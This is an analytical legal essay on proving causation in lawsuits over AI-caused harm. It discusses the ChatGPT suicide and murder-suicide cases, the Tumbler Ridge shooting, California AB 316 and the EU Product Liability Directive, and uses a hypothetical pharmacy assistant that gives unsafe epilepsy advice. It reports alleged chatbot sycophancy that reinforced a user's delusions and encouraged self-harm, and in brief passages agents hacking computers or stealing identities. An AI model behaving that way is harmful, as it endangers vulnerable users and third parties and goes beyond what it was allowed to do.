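On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, in a single proceeding. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused the suits, including challenges to the pleadings, until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the suits. The Raine family and the bank representing the estate of a woman killed by her son opposed it.

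The petition that led to the order describes the same design in every case: a memory that collects intimate details, a human manner, excessive agreement, constant encouragement to keep chatting and availability at all hours. Evidence about whether such features can cause psychological harm could serve all the claimants. But each case raises separate questions about whether the features harmed that particular person and what effect the person's later choices had. Three of the original claimants, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves, so OpenAI cannot argue that a suicide broke the chain of causation, though it can still dispute that the chats made them ill.

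The petition also cites the California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. OpenAI's software cannot commit that crime, and proving that a person at the company meant to encourage anyone would be very hard. But the statute undermines the idea that a suicide is always the dead person's act alone, because the legislature plainly thought that somebody who encourages one can share the responsibility.

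The proceeding is likely to grow. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count thirteen new complaints over two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Lawyers for four private claimants expect their cases to join the other California suits.

### Lyons: two deaths after the same conversations

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. His estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI in federal court. Her complaint alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and that it finally convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. The complaint also explicitly alleges but-for causation, claiming that neither death would have happened without his "relationship"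 with ChatGPT. The bank representing his mother's estate is suing separately in the coordinated state proceeding.

OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the *Lyons* case because of the parallel state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, doubting that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. He ruled only on the parallel proceedings and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused any harm. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, lists the order on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which readers could mistake for a ruling on the substance of the claim.

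He also wrote, in a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that asking whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same as asking whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. What OpenAI knew about the risk of violence to others may also differ from what it knew about the risk of self-harm.

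The killing follows directly from the alleged delusion. If a man sincerely believes that his mother is trying to kill him, an attack on her is a foreseeable result, and the exception for a state of mind that the defendant produced fits well. His suicide could have come from the same delusion or from horror at what he had just done. If it was horror, the killing is itself an intervening cause between the chats and the suicide. A court might still find both deaths within the risk, but the estate has one more causal link to prove for the suicide.

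The defence can point to Soelberg's mental health, which had been getting worse since 2018, and to his estate's concession in its complaint that he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT told him. This is a better argument against factual causation than against proximate cause, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be delusional. It is also weaker against his mother's estate in one respect, because she is not accused of using ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot say that she misused it or broke its terms.

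### The two shootings

After the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI would find it harder to say that it could not have known about Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026 she killed two members of her family and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over gun violence, and the company had closed it. Staff discussed whether to tell the police and decided not to. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia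 Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned of only after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The claimants make two causal arguments that are easy to confuse. They accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack through what ChatGPT wrote, and of negligence in failing to alert the police. Either ChatGPT's words or the failure to alert the police could have been a cause of the attack even if the other was not.

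In a motion that became public in December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also said that after a run of cautious replies she complained about the newer version and announced that she would use another company's model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90% (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). The fall in use is quite good evidence that ChatGPT was not driving her actions in the final months, although earlier conversations could have had a lasting effect. The refusals are more awkward for the company, because so many of them gave it reason to worry about her.

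In defense of its silence, OpenAI argues that it has no special duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The California Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. A therapist has a professional relationship with the patient and can judge how serious a threat is. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account, but they had never met the user, and a description of gun violence need not identify a victim.

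If the court finds a duty to warn, OpenAI can hardly call the shooting a superseding cause, because violence by the user would be the whole reason for the duty. If it finds no duty, the negligence claim over OpenAI's failure to warn fails before the court considers causation. The argument about a later crime therefore adds very little here, and the claim will depend mostly on the decision about duty.

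The families would still have to prove factual causation. To take invented figures, suppose there was a 0.8 probability that a report in June 2025 would have led the police to act, and a 0.6 probability that their action would have prevented an attack eight months later. The probability that a report would have prevented the attack is then 0.48, just short of more likely than not. Evidence about what the police already knew and which weapons were in the house could raise or lower these figures substantially. Much of that evidence is in British Columbia, and Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI gave this in September as one of its reasons for holding the trials there.

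### A jury verdict on a harm with many causes

In a related case in March 2026, a California jury decided causation against Meta and Google, finding them liable for harming a teenager's mental health through social media and awarding $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Anxiety and depression can have many causes, such as family trouble, bullying and inherited risk, so a defendant can always argue that something else caused the harm.

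A jury does not explain its verdict, so the verdict does not show how the jurors weighed one cause against another. Under California's substantial-factor test, the claimant only had to prove that the apps made more than a trivial contribution. The standard of proof applies to whether they did so, not to the size of the contribution. A juror who is 60% sure that the apps accounted for a fifth of a girl's distress should therefore find causation, while one who is 40% sure that they accounted for nearly all of it should not.

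The social media verdict is only a partial guide to *Raine*. Distress comes in degrees, so an app can worsen it without being its main cause, and the girl would not otherwise have suffered the extra distress. But the harm in *Raine* is a death, and if Adam Raine would have died at the same time without ChatGPT, the chats did not cause his death under the but-for test, even if they added to his misery. The social media jurors also had no suicide to consider as a superseding cause.

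Claimants suing over chatbots have another advantage over those suing over social media. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the social media claimants had to blame the design of the apps and distinguish it from the posts. A chatbot company's own model writes the harmful words, so there is usually no other user's post to blame instead.

Law360 also reports that the jurors did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. His testimony could have shown what Meta knew, but not what made one girl ill. Still, jurors who distrust a company may be less willing to believe its explanation of an injury, including in a chatbot trial.

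### The machine's own conduct

A company could also argue that the model's output was the later act. Its engineers trained a system that composes its own answers. They never wrote the words "ten days", and on this argument nobody chose that answer. If a human adviser had devised the schedule himself, a court might well ask whether his decision superseded the mistakes of whoever trained him.

The argument was weak even without a statute. A dog's owner cannot escape liability by saying that the dog decided to bite. A model that writes unexpected sentences is doing what its developer built it to do, and the firm that offers it to the public chose to accept that unpredictability. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected Air Canada's similar suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

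Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the epilepsy case, this rule covers the developer, the fine-tuning firm and the pharmacy.

Defendants keep their other defences under the statute, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The pharmacy could not argue that the assistant chose ten days by itself, but it could argue that the woman would have stopped just as fast without the assistant, or that the developer had hidden a known defect. The statute does not itself make anyone liable, so the woman would still have to prove negligence.

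The statute bars a company from arguing that "the model did it", but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the model would do it. The two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, so judges will have to decide when evidence of unpredictability is really the forbidden defence in other words. They could use the reasoning in *Bigbee* and ask only whether the general kind of output was foreseeable. Showing that nobody predicted the exact words would then not help the defendant, but evidence that the whole kind of failure was unknown at the time would still count.

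The statute will probably matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions as well as writing text. When an assistant gives bad advice, a person has to act on it before anyone is hurt, and the company can blame that person. But when an agent breaks into another firm's computers while doing a harmless task, nobody else made a later decision, so the company would naturally blame the agent's autonomy. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints against OpenAI already raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes, and that Iowa's includes a separate count over how the company tested autonomous agents. Iowa sued in its own courts, though, where the California statute need not apply.

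The statute may not apply to the best-known California cases either. Adam Raine and the two people in the Connecticut case died in 2025, before it took effect, and California courts normally presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of earlier conduct. A judge could avoid the presumption by treating the statute as a rule about what a defendant may argue at a trial held after 2025.

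## Linking the developer's fault to the injury

A judge who rejects the argument that the model acted by itself still has to decide whether the injury would have happened even if the developer had been careful. Suppose the woman with epilepsy sues the developer for negligence and proves that it never tested its model's answers to people who want to stop a medicine, and that the ten-day schedule caused her seizure. She could still lose, because careful testing might not have stopped the model from producing that schedule.

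Legal scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation. The careless aspect of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm, not just the conduct as a whole. Releasing the model was a but-for cause of her injury, since she could not have taken its advice if it had not been released. But if the developer could properly have released the model after testing it, the court has to ask what the tests would have changed.

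### What the missing tests would have changed

The woman has to show that the tests would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the results, and that its changes would have prevented the answer she received.

In the invented deletion tests, the model gave an unsafe schedule in 2% of answers when the context included neither the leaflet nor her message about a holiday. A developer testing the model without that material would have seen roughly the same rate. The chance of seeing at least one unsafe schedule in *n* questions is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.33 for 20 questions and 0.98 for 200. Her claim may therefore depend on how many questions a careful developer would have asked.

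Suppose a careful developer would have asked 200. Suppose also that there was a 0.80 chance that this developer would have acted on the results, and a 0.85 chance that its changes would have prevented her answer:

0.98 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.67

So the missing tests probably led to the answer. But on the earlier figures, the probability that the answer caused her injury is 0.57, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.38. She would lose even though the developer was careless and its model's answer probably injured her.

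The developer might argue that it would have ignored the results. The House of Lords rejected this kind of argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a doctor who failed to attend a sick child. A defendant cannot escape liability by saying that it would have been careless again. If changing the model was the only careful response to the results, the 0.80 becomes 1 and the final product rises to 0.48, still just too low.

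### Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that requirements like this will let many AI developers escape liability. His argument, as Ramakrishnan reports it and as Weil put it himself in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, runs roughly as follows:

1. To win in negligence, a claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented her injury.
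2. Models are so opaque that nobody can trace how a missing precaution led to a particular output, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably safe.
3. Many claimants therefore cannot prove the link, even against a careless developer.
4. Developers that do not pay for the harm they cause will take too many risks with other people's safety.
5. Strict liability makes a developer pay without proof of carelessness, so the claimant no longer has to prove the link.

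Weil allows for exceptions. If two developers take a standard precaution and a third does not, someone injured by the third developer's model may well win a negligence claim.

He doesn't expect American product liability to help much more. Its strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a company shipping a model with the wrong parameters. For a defective design, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented her injury, so she faces much the same problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also says that product liability for designs and warnings has drifted towards negligence.

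Weil would instead use the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a company that blasts rock pays for the damage however careful it was. He thinks courts could apply this rule to some advanced AI systems but are unlikely to do so without persuasion. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he describes a Rhode Island bill he helped design. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort (a civil wrong) if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

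The second premise is the weakest, because rerunning the model can often show what a precaution would have done. An expert can ask a saved copy of the model the 200 missing questions, make the changes that a careful developer would have made and replay the woman's conversation. If the changes reduce unsafe schedules from 30% of answers to 4.5%, the probability that they would have prevented hers is 0.85. Causation would be much harder for her to prove if nobody had kept the model or if no known change would have worked, and Weil's argument is more convincing in those cases.

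### Judging a machine without opening it

Ramakrishnan's first reply is that courts have never needed to understand the inner workings of whoever or whatever made a mistake. They judge a surgeon's error without examining the surgeon's neurons. In a claim against an employer for careless supervision, they look at accident rates and the quality of the training. In a claim against a carmaker over a design, they look at the company's policies, its decisions and the death rate for that model of car. All these kinds of evidence exist for AI developers too.

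This is a good reply to the claim that courts cannot decide whether a developer was careless. It does less to show that the carelessness caused a particular injury, and Ramakrishnan concedes that this second difficulty has "somewhat greater force". For example, knowing that a hospital trained its surgeons badly doesn't show that better training would have saved a particular patient.

He answers that judges already relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For example, if a drug company fails to warn of a side effect, the patient has to show that she would have followed a warning she never saw. Many American courts presume that she would have followed it unless there is evidence that she would not, a rule called the heeding presumption.

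The pharmacy's missing instruction resembles a missing warning, except that it was meant for the model. A court would need a presumption less there, because an expert can test the instruction's effect by experiment. The presumption would be much more useful for a warning to the woman herself, such as a line on the screen telling her not to stop without seeing a pharmacist, because nobody can test its effect that way.

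Courts have sometimes gone further. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard. The sailor had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full damages. In other cases, judges have relaxed or reversed the burden of proof on causation because the defendant's carelessness was so serious. They did so on a large scale in asbestos cases, and also in cases about a drug when nobody could tell which company had made the doses that caused the harm. In the drug cases, they let claimants recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share.

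Ramakrishnan also points out that an American jury usually decides carelessness and causation together, in one verdict without reasons. Strong evidence of carelessness can therefore make up for weak evidence of causation. This is probably how juries behave, but it is poorly justified, because a developer's recklessness in skipping a test does not make it any more likely that the test would have worked.

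### The overdose in *Zuchowicz*

The most useful of his examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeal that Judge Guido Calabresi decided under Connecticut law. In February 1989 Patricia Zuchowicz filled a prescription at a naval hospital for 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose. She took that amount for a month and the maximum dose for about two months more. In October doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and usually fatal disease of the blood vessels in the lungs. She died in December 1991. The government admitted that the prescription was careless, so the parties disputed only causation.

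In Zuchowicz v. United States, Judge Calabresi divided the dispute over causation into two questions. Zuchowicz's husband, who continued her case, had to show that Danocrine caused her disease and also that the overdose did, since a normal dose might have made her just as ill. So few people had ever taken such a large dose that no study could compare its effects with those of a normal dose.

A lung specialist linked the disease to Danocrine by ruling out the other drugs known to cause it and testifying that its timing fitted. To link the disease to the overdose, Calabresi relied on what scholars call the causal-link rule. If an act was careless because it increased the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. The careless party then has to produce evidence that it did not. Calabresi illustrated the rule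 with *Martin v. Herzog*, a New York case about a night-time collision with a vehicle that had no lights. The law requires lights to prevent such collisions, so the driver without them had to show, for instance, that a full moon had made them unnecessary.

The court upheld the award of about $1 million. It also had some direct evidence, because the specialist believed, based on the timing, that the overdose and not just the drug was responsible. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually favourable to claimants, though he finds milder versions throughout negligence law.

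The rule fits the woman's claim against the developer well. Careful developers test medical advice because untested models may give dangerous advice, as this one did to her. She would still have to prove in the ordinary way that the schedule caused her seizure, as Mr Zuchowicz had to for the drug. She would succeed, because the earlier figures give a probability of 0.57 that it did. The court could then infer that the lack of testing led to the schedule, unless the developer produced evidence that testing would have made no difference.

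Calabresi gave no figure for how much the carelessness must increase the risk, which is a weakness. If carelessness raised the chance of an accident from 10% to 12%, it would have caused only about one in six of the accidents that happened, assuming carelessness never prevents an accident. A court that inferred causation in every such case would usually be wrong. But he did require a "strong causal link", which a judge could reasonably take to exclude small increases, at least when someone has measured them.

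### When nobody should have released the model

Weil raises a further problem that relaxing the requirements of proof would not solve. Some failures may come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so an injured person could not point to a precaution the developer failed to take. He compares the developer to the driver of a large car who hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system.

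Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find it careless to carry on an activity that nobody can make safe enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that knew it could not prevent serious harm and released its model anyway. He found no case in which a developer had tried that defence. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

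His reply also removes the problem of tortious-aspect causation. If the careless act was releasing the model at all, the court asks what would have happened if the developer had not released it. The woman could not have received its answer, so she doesn't have to show what any test would have found. But she would have to prove that the model was too dangerous to release, which is far harder than proving that the developer skipped a test. A model that gives safe answers to millions of people is unlikely to be judged too dangerous to release just because it sometimes gets epilepsy medicine wrong.

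### The malfunction doctrine

Relaxed rules on causation do little to help a claimant who cannot show that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the jury could infer that its developer was careless without further evidence. Courts already do something similar for ordinary products that obviously malfunction. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

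He suggests defining a malfunction either as something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear expectation of safety. The woman's case fits the second definition, since customers expect a pharmacy's assistant not to recommend dangerous doses.

The doctrine would also help with a shortage of experts. Many people who understand advanced models work for the developers, used to work for them or own shares in them. Outside testers depend on the developers for access. A claimant may therefore obtain all the records and still find nobody able and willing to explain them to a jury.

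The proposal makes only carelessness easier to prove, so she still has to prove causation, but the inference of carelessness can also help her do that. Ramakrishnan thinks an egregious malfunction suggests that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have detected the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. If it omitted the precaution, the first link in her chain, that the tests would have revealed the danger, follows from the inference. If it knew, the missing tests no longer matter, and she has to show only that a careful developer would have fixed the model or held it back.

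### What strict liability leaves to prove

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the developer was careless or that carelessness caused her injury. She still has to prove that the model's output was a factual cause of the injury. If she would have stopped taking her tablets in ten days anyway, the developer owes her nothing.

On the figures used here, strict liability and the causal-link rule both leave her with the same 0.57 to prove. The results differ mainly when she cannot show that anyone was careless, or when the developer can show that careful conduct would not have helped. She wins these cases under strict liability but loses them in negligence. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about whether she should win them, since opacity turns out to matter less than the number of harmful failures that careful developers cannot prevent or judges' willingness to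 relax the proof.

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would stop judges from thinking about fault. When the evidence of causation is unclear, judges would probably still favour claimants if the developer had behaved badly, but without saying so. Or they might become stricter about causation and dismiss claims that would have survived in negligence.

He also has an economic objection. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $5 trillion under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence it does, because the safer choice might persuade a jury that it was careful. Weil would deal with such risks through punitive damages,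 which are extra damages meant to punish or deter. If a model caused a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the disaster it had risked. He accepts that this would be a major change, since American courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages.

Strict liability for the most dangerous systems might not cover the woman. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would apply only to the most powerful models and only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI need different rules. Her case supports their view, because a pharmacy's assistant is quite like an ordinary product that did not work safely and nothing like blasting rock.

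### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985 and covers software as a product. Under it, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In the consultation beforehand, many respondents called the burden of proof an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS, and the problem is worst for complex products.

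Under the directive, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Since the defect, and not just the product, must have caused the damage, the directive keeps a requirement similar to tortious-aspect causation. To prove causation, the woman has to show that the assistant's tendency to give unsafe schedules caused her injury, but not which careless decision produced that tendency.

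The pharmacy may dispute that bad advice is a defect in a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The court was applying the old directive, and software that composes new advice for each customer is different from a printed page. Courts will have to decide how much that difference matters.

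As corrected in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, so if the pharmacy launched its assistant in November, the parties may argue over whether later changes made it a new product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

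EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. People normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done so. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, covering events up to July 2026, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other countries, including Germany and Italy, had drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

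### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, once a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the defendant has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The woman could probably meet this condition with a copy of the chat and her hospital records. She could then ask for the pharmacy's instructions, the leaflet, the test results and complaints from other customers. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would stop a firm from handing over a mass of unexplained log entries.

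Article 10 then allows several presumptions:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
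| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If a firm hides evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but does not directly presume that the defect caused the injury. The safety rules may not help with a pharmacy assistant that falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk groups. A pharmacy could also argue that a neat, plausible schedule is not an "obvious" malfunction, although any pharmacist would see the mistake at once.

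The fourth presumption helps her most. If she establishes that the assistant tended to give dangerously fast schedules, a seizure during a fast withdrawal is the kind of damage one would expect. The court would presume that the defect caused the seizure, so she would not have to prove what she would have done without the answer, or that she would not have had the seizure anyway.

The last presumption is harder to interpret, because the articles do not define "likely". If the word means more likely than not, the presumption adds nothing in countries where that is already the ordinary standard of proof, though it would still help claimants in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced. If it means something less, a claimant who shows a probability of only 0.45 might win. Courts may interpret the word differently until the Court of Justice rules on it.

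The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The pharmacy could produce messages in which the woman told a friend, before she opened the chat, that she would be off her tablets in ten days. The directive doesn't specify how strong such evidence must be.

A firm also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence covers only part of Weil's problem of unpreventable behaviour, because a developer may still be liable for a dangerous tendency that it could have discovered but had no way to remove.

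### The withdrawn proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The Council of the EU described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims. Its main presumption addressed tortious-aspect causation. A court would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output only if the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the output, and that the output caused her damage. If the system was not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult for her.

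For a physical injury like the woman's, the surviving directive is clearly better than the withdrawn proposal. The proposal would have helped her connect the missing tests to the ten-day schedule, but she would still have had to prove that the schedule caused her seizure. The directive can help her connect the schedule to the seizure, and it doesn't require any connection to the tests.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to the website AI Standard of Care. This left gaps because the Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as money lost by following an assistant's bad financial advice. A developer is also not liable if it never placed the model on the market or put it into service, which could exclude harm from an agent that breaks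 into another company's computers during a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents of this kind have renewed calls for EU rules on AI liability. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The epilepsy case under each rule

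Suppose the woman lived in Hungary, which has put the directive into national law, and the pharmacy launched its assistant there in 2027. Compared with an American negligence claim against the developer, she would have much less to prove:

| Question | American negligence | Strict liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the developer careless? | She must prove it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
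| Was the assistant defective? | Useful evidence of carelessness | Depends on the rule | She must prove it, or rely on a presumption |
| Did the missing tests lead to the schedule? | She must prove it, perhaps with relaxed proof | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Did the schedule cause the seizure? | She must prove it | She must prove it | She must prove it, or rely on a presumption |

Under the directive, she could also claim against the pharmacy as a manufacturer if it had put its own name on the assistant and presented it as its own product.

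Some technical evidence would matter in any jurisdiction. A copy of the chat proves what the assistant told her. Repeated runs with the original context show whether it gave unsafe schedules often or very rarely. Frequent unsafe schedules would help to establish a defect in Europe and make carelessness more plausible in America. The pharmacy might also use reruns in its defence, for example to show that its assistant is very unlikely to have written the chat she submitted.

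In an American claim about skipped tests, she would also want a saved copy of the model to run those tests on, and the developer's records of how it responded to similar warnings. Both would matter less under the directive. Under either system, she would seldom need influence functions or attribution graphs unless she blamed a particular set of training data or a firm denied that the tendency came from its model.

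### Paying for harm a firm did not cause

Presumptions can make firms pay for injuries they did not cause. Suppose 100 people sue over unsafe schedules, and the probability that the schedule caused the injury is 40% in each case. If each person has to prove causation, all of them lose, including about 40 whom the assistant injured. If the court instead presumes causation and the firm has no evidence to rebut it, all 100 win, and the firm pays about two and a half times the harm it caused, because the assistant did not injure about 60 of them.

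That could discourage firms from offering useful services. Ramakrishnan makes a related point against strict liability in general. Many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay its developer, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if their insurance against injury costs more than the extra safety is worth to them.

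One reply is that the ordinary rule makes the same kind of mistake. If the probability were 60% for each of the 100 people, all of them would win without any presumption, and the firm would pay for about 40 injuries it did not cause. No all-or-nothing rule can avoid errors when the evidence is uncertain. The choice of rule only changes who bears them, and there is a reasonable case for putting more of them on a firm that sold a defective product than on the person who used it.

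Hilbert's second reply is that the uncertainty often exists because the firm has the evidence and the claimant does not. A rebuttable presumption gives the firm a reason to keep records and to produce the evidence it has. *Zuchowicz* is a harder case for this reply, because no record the government held could have shown what a normal dose would have done to one patient.

A third possibility is to pay injured people from a common fund. Hilbert points to the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would spread the cost of doubtful cases across the industry without blaming one firm, though a careless developer might contribute no more than a careful one.

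These replies are strongest on why the assistant gave the schedule, because the firms have most of that evidence. They are much weaker on what the woman would have done without the schedule, because the best evidence of that is in her messages, search history and medicine cabinet. Article 9 allows the pharmacy to request this evidence if it shows a need for it. But Article 10 contains no presumption against a claimant who refuses to hand it over, so national courts will have to decide what to infer from a refusal.

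## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

A court could find several firms liable for the same broken hip. The pharmacy left out its instruction, the fine-tuning firm trained the model to favour direct answers over refusals, and the developer never tested it on questions about stopping medicines. The court would then have to decide how much each firm pays, and who bears the loss if one of them has no money.

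### How courts share out the damages

Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect all her damages from any one of the firms. A firm that pays more than its share can then claim reimbursement from the others, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each firm owes her only its own share. Either way, a rule called comparative fault usually reduces her damages by her own share of the fault, and many American states give her nothing if most of the fault was hers.

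Suppose her damages are $300,000, with $200,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $100,000 for pain. The jury puts 50% of the fault on the pharmacy, 20% on the developer, 20% on the fine-tuning firm and 10% on her, so she can claim $270,000. But the fine-tuning firm is bankrupt. In negligence cases, California applies joint liability to financial losses and several liability to pain.

| Rule | What she collects | What she loses to the bankruptcy |
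|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $270,000 | Nothing |
| California's mixed rule | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| Several only | $210,000 | $60,000 |

Under full joint liability, the pharmacy and the developer must cover the bankrupt firm's $60,000. If they split it in proportion to their fault, the pharmacy pays about $193,000 in total and the developer about $77,000. Joint liability protects the injured person, but it can be harsh on a rich firm that was only slightly at fault. The firms' contracts may shift the cost among them, but not onto her.

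Lior would hold everyone who controls an AI system jointly and severally liable for the harm it causes. She expects liability to fall mainly on developers at first, and more often on operators as use of the systems spreads. The EU's Product Liability Directive also makes firms jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage.

Contributors who did nothing wrong, such as the man who wrote the forum post, get no share of the fault. A company could well have a share if it sold the developer a collection of medical texts and falsely claimed that pharmacists had checked them.

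The woman's share is harder to set. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, places a user's decision to follow a medical app's recommendation within the victim's "own sphere", a phrase from model rules that European scholars drafted. But Kim also asks whether a reasonable user is trusting or sceptical, since exaggerated claims about AI encourage people to trust it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, warn of what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the nearest human even if that person had little practical control. A customer who follows a schedule from her own pharmacy's website is in that position, so a 10% share for her seems generous to the firms.

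### When nobody knows which model it was

Suppose instead that the woman got her schedule from a general chat assistant on a borrowed laptop. She has a printout of the answer but cannot remember which of three assistants produced it. Courts have relaxed the requirement to prove causation in similar cases, though none of their rules fits this case well.

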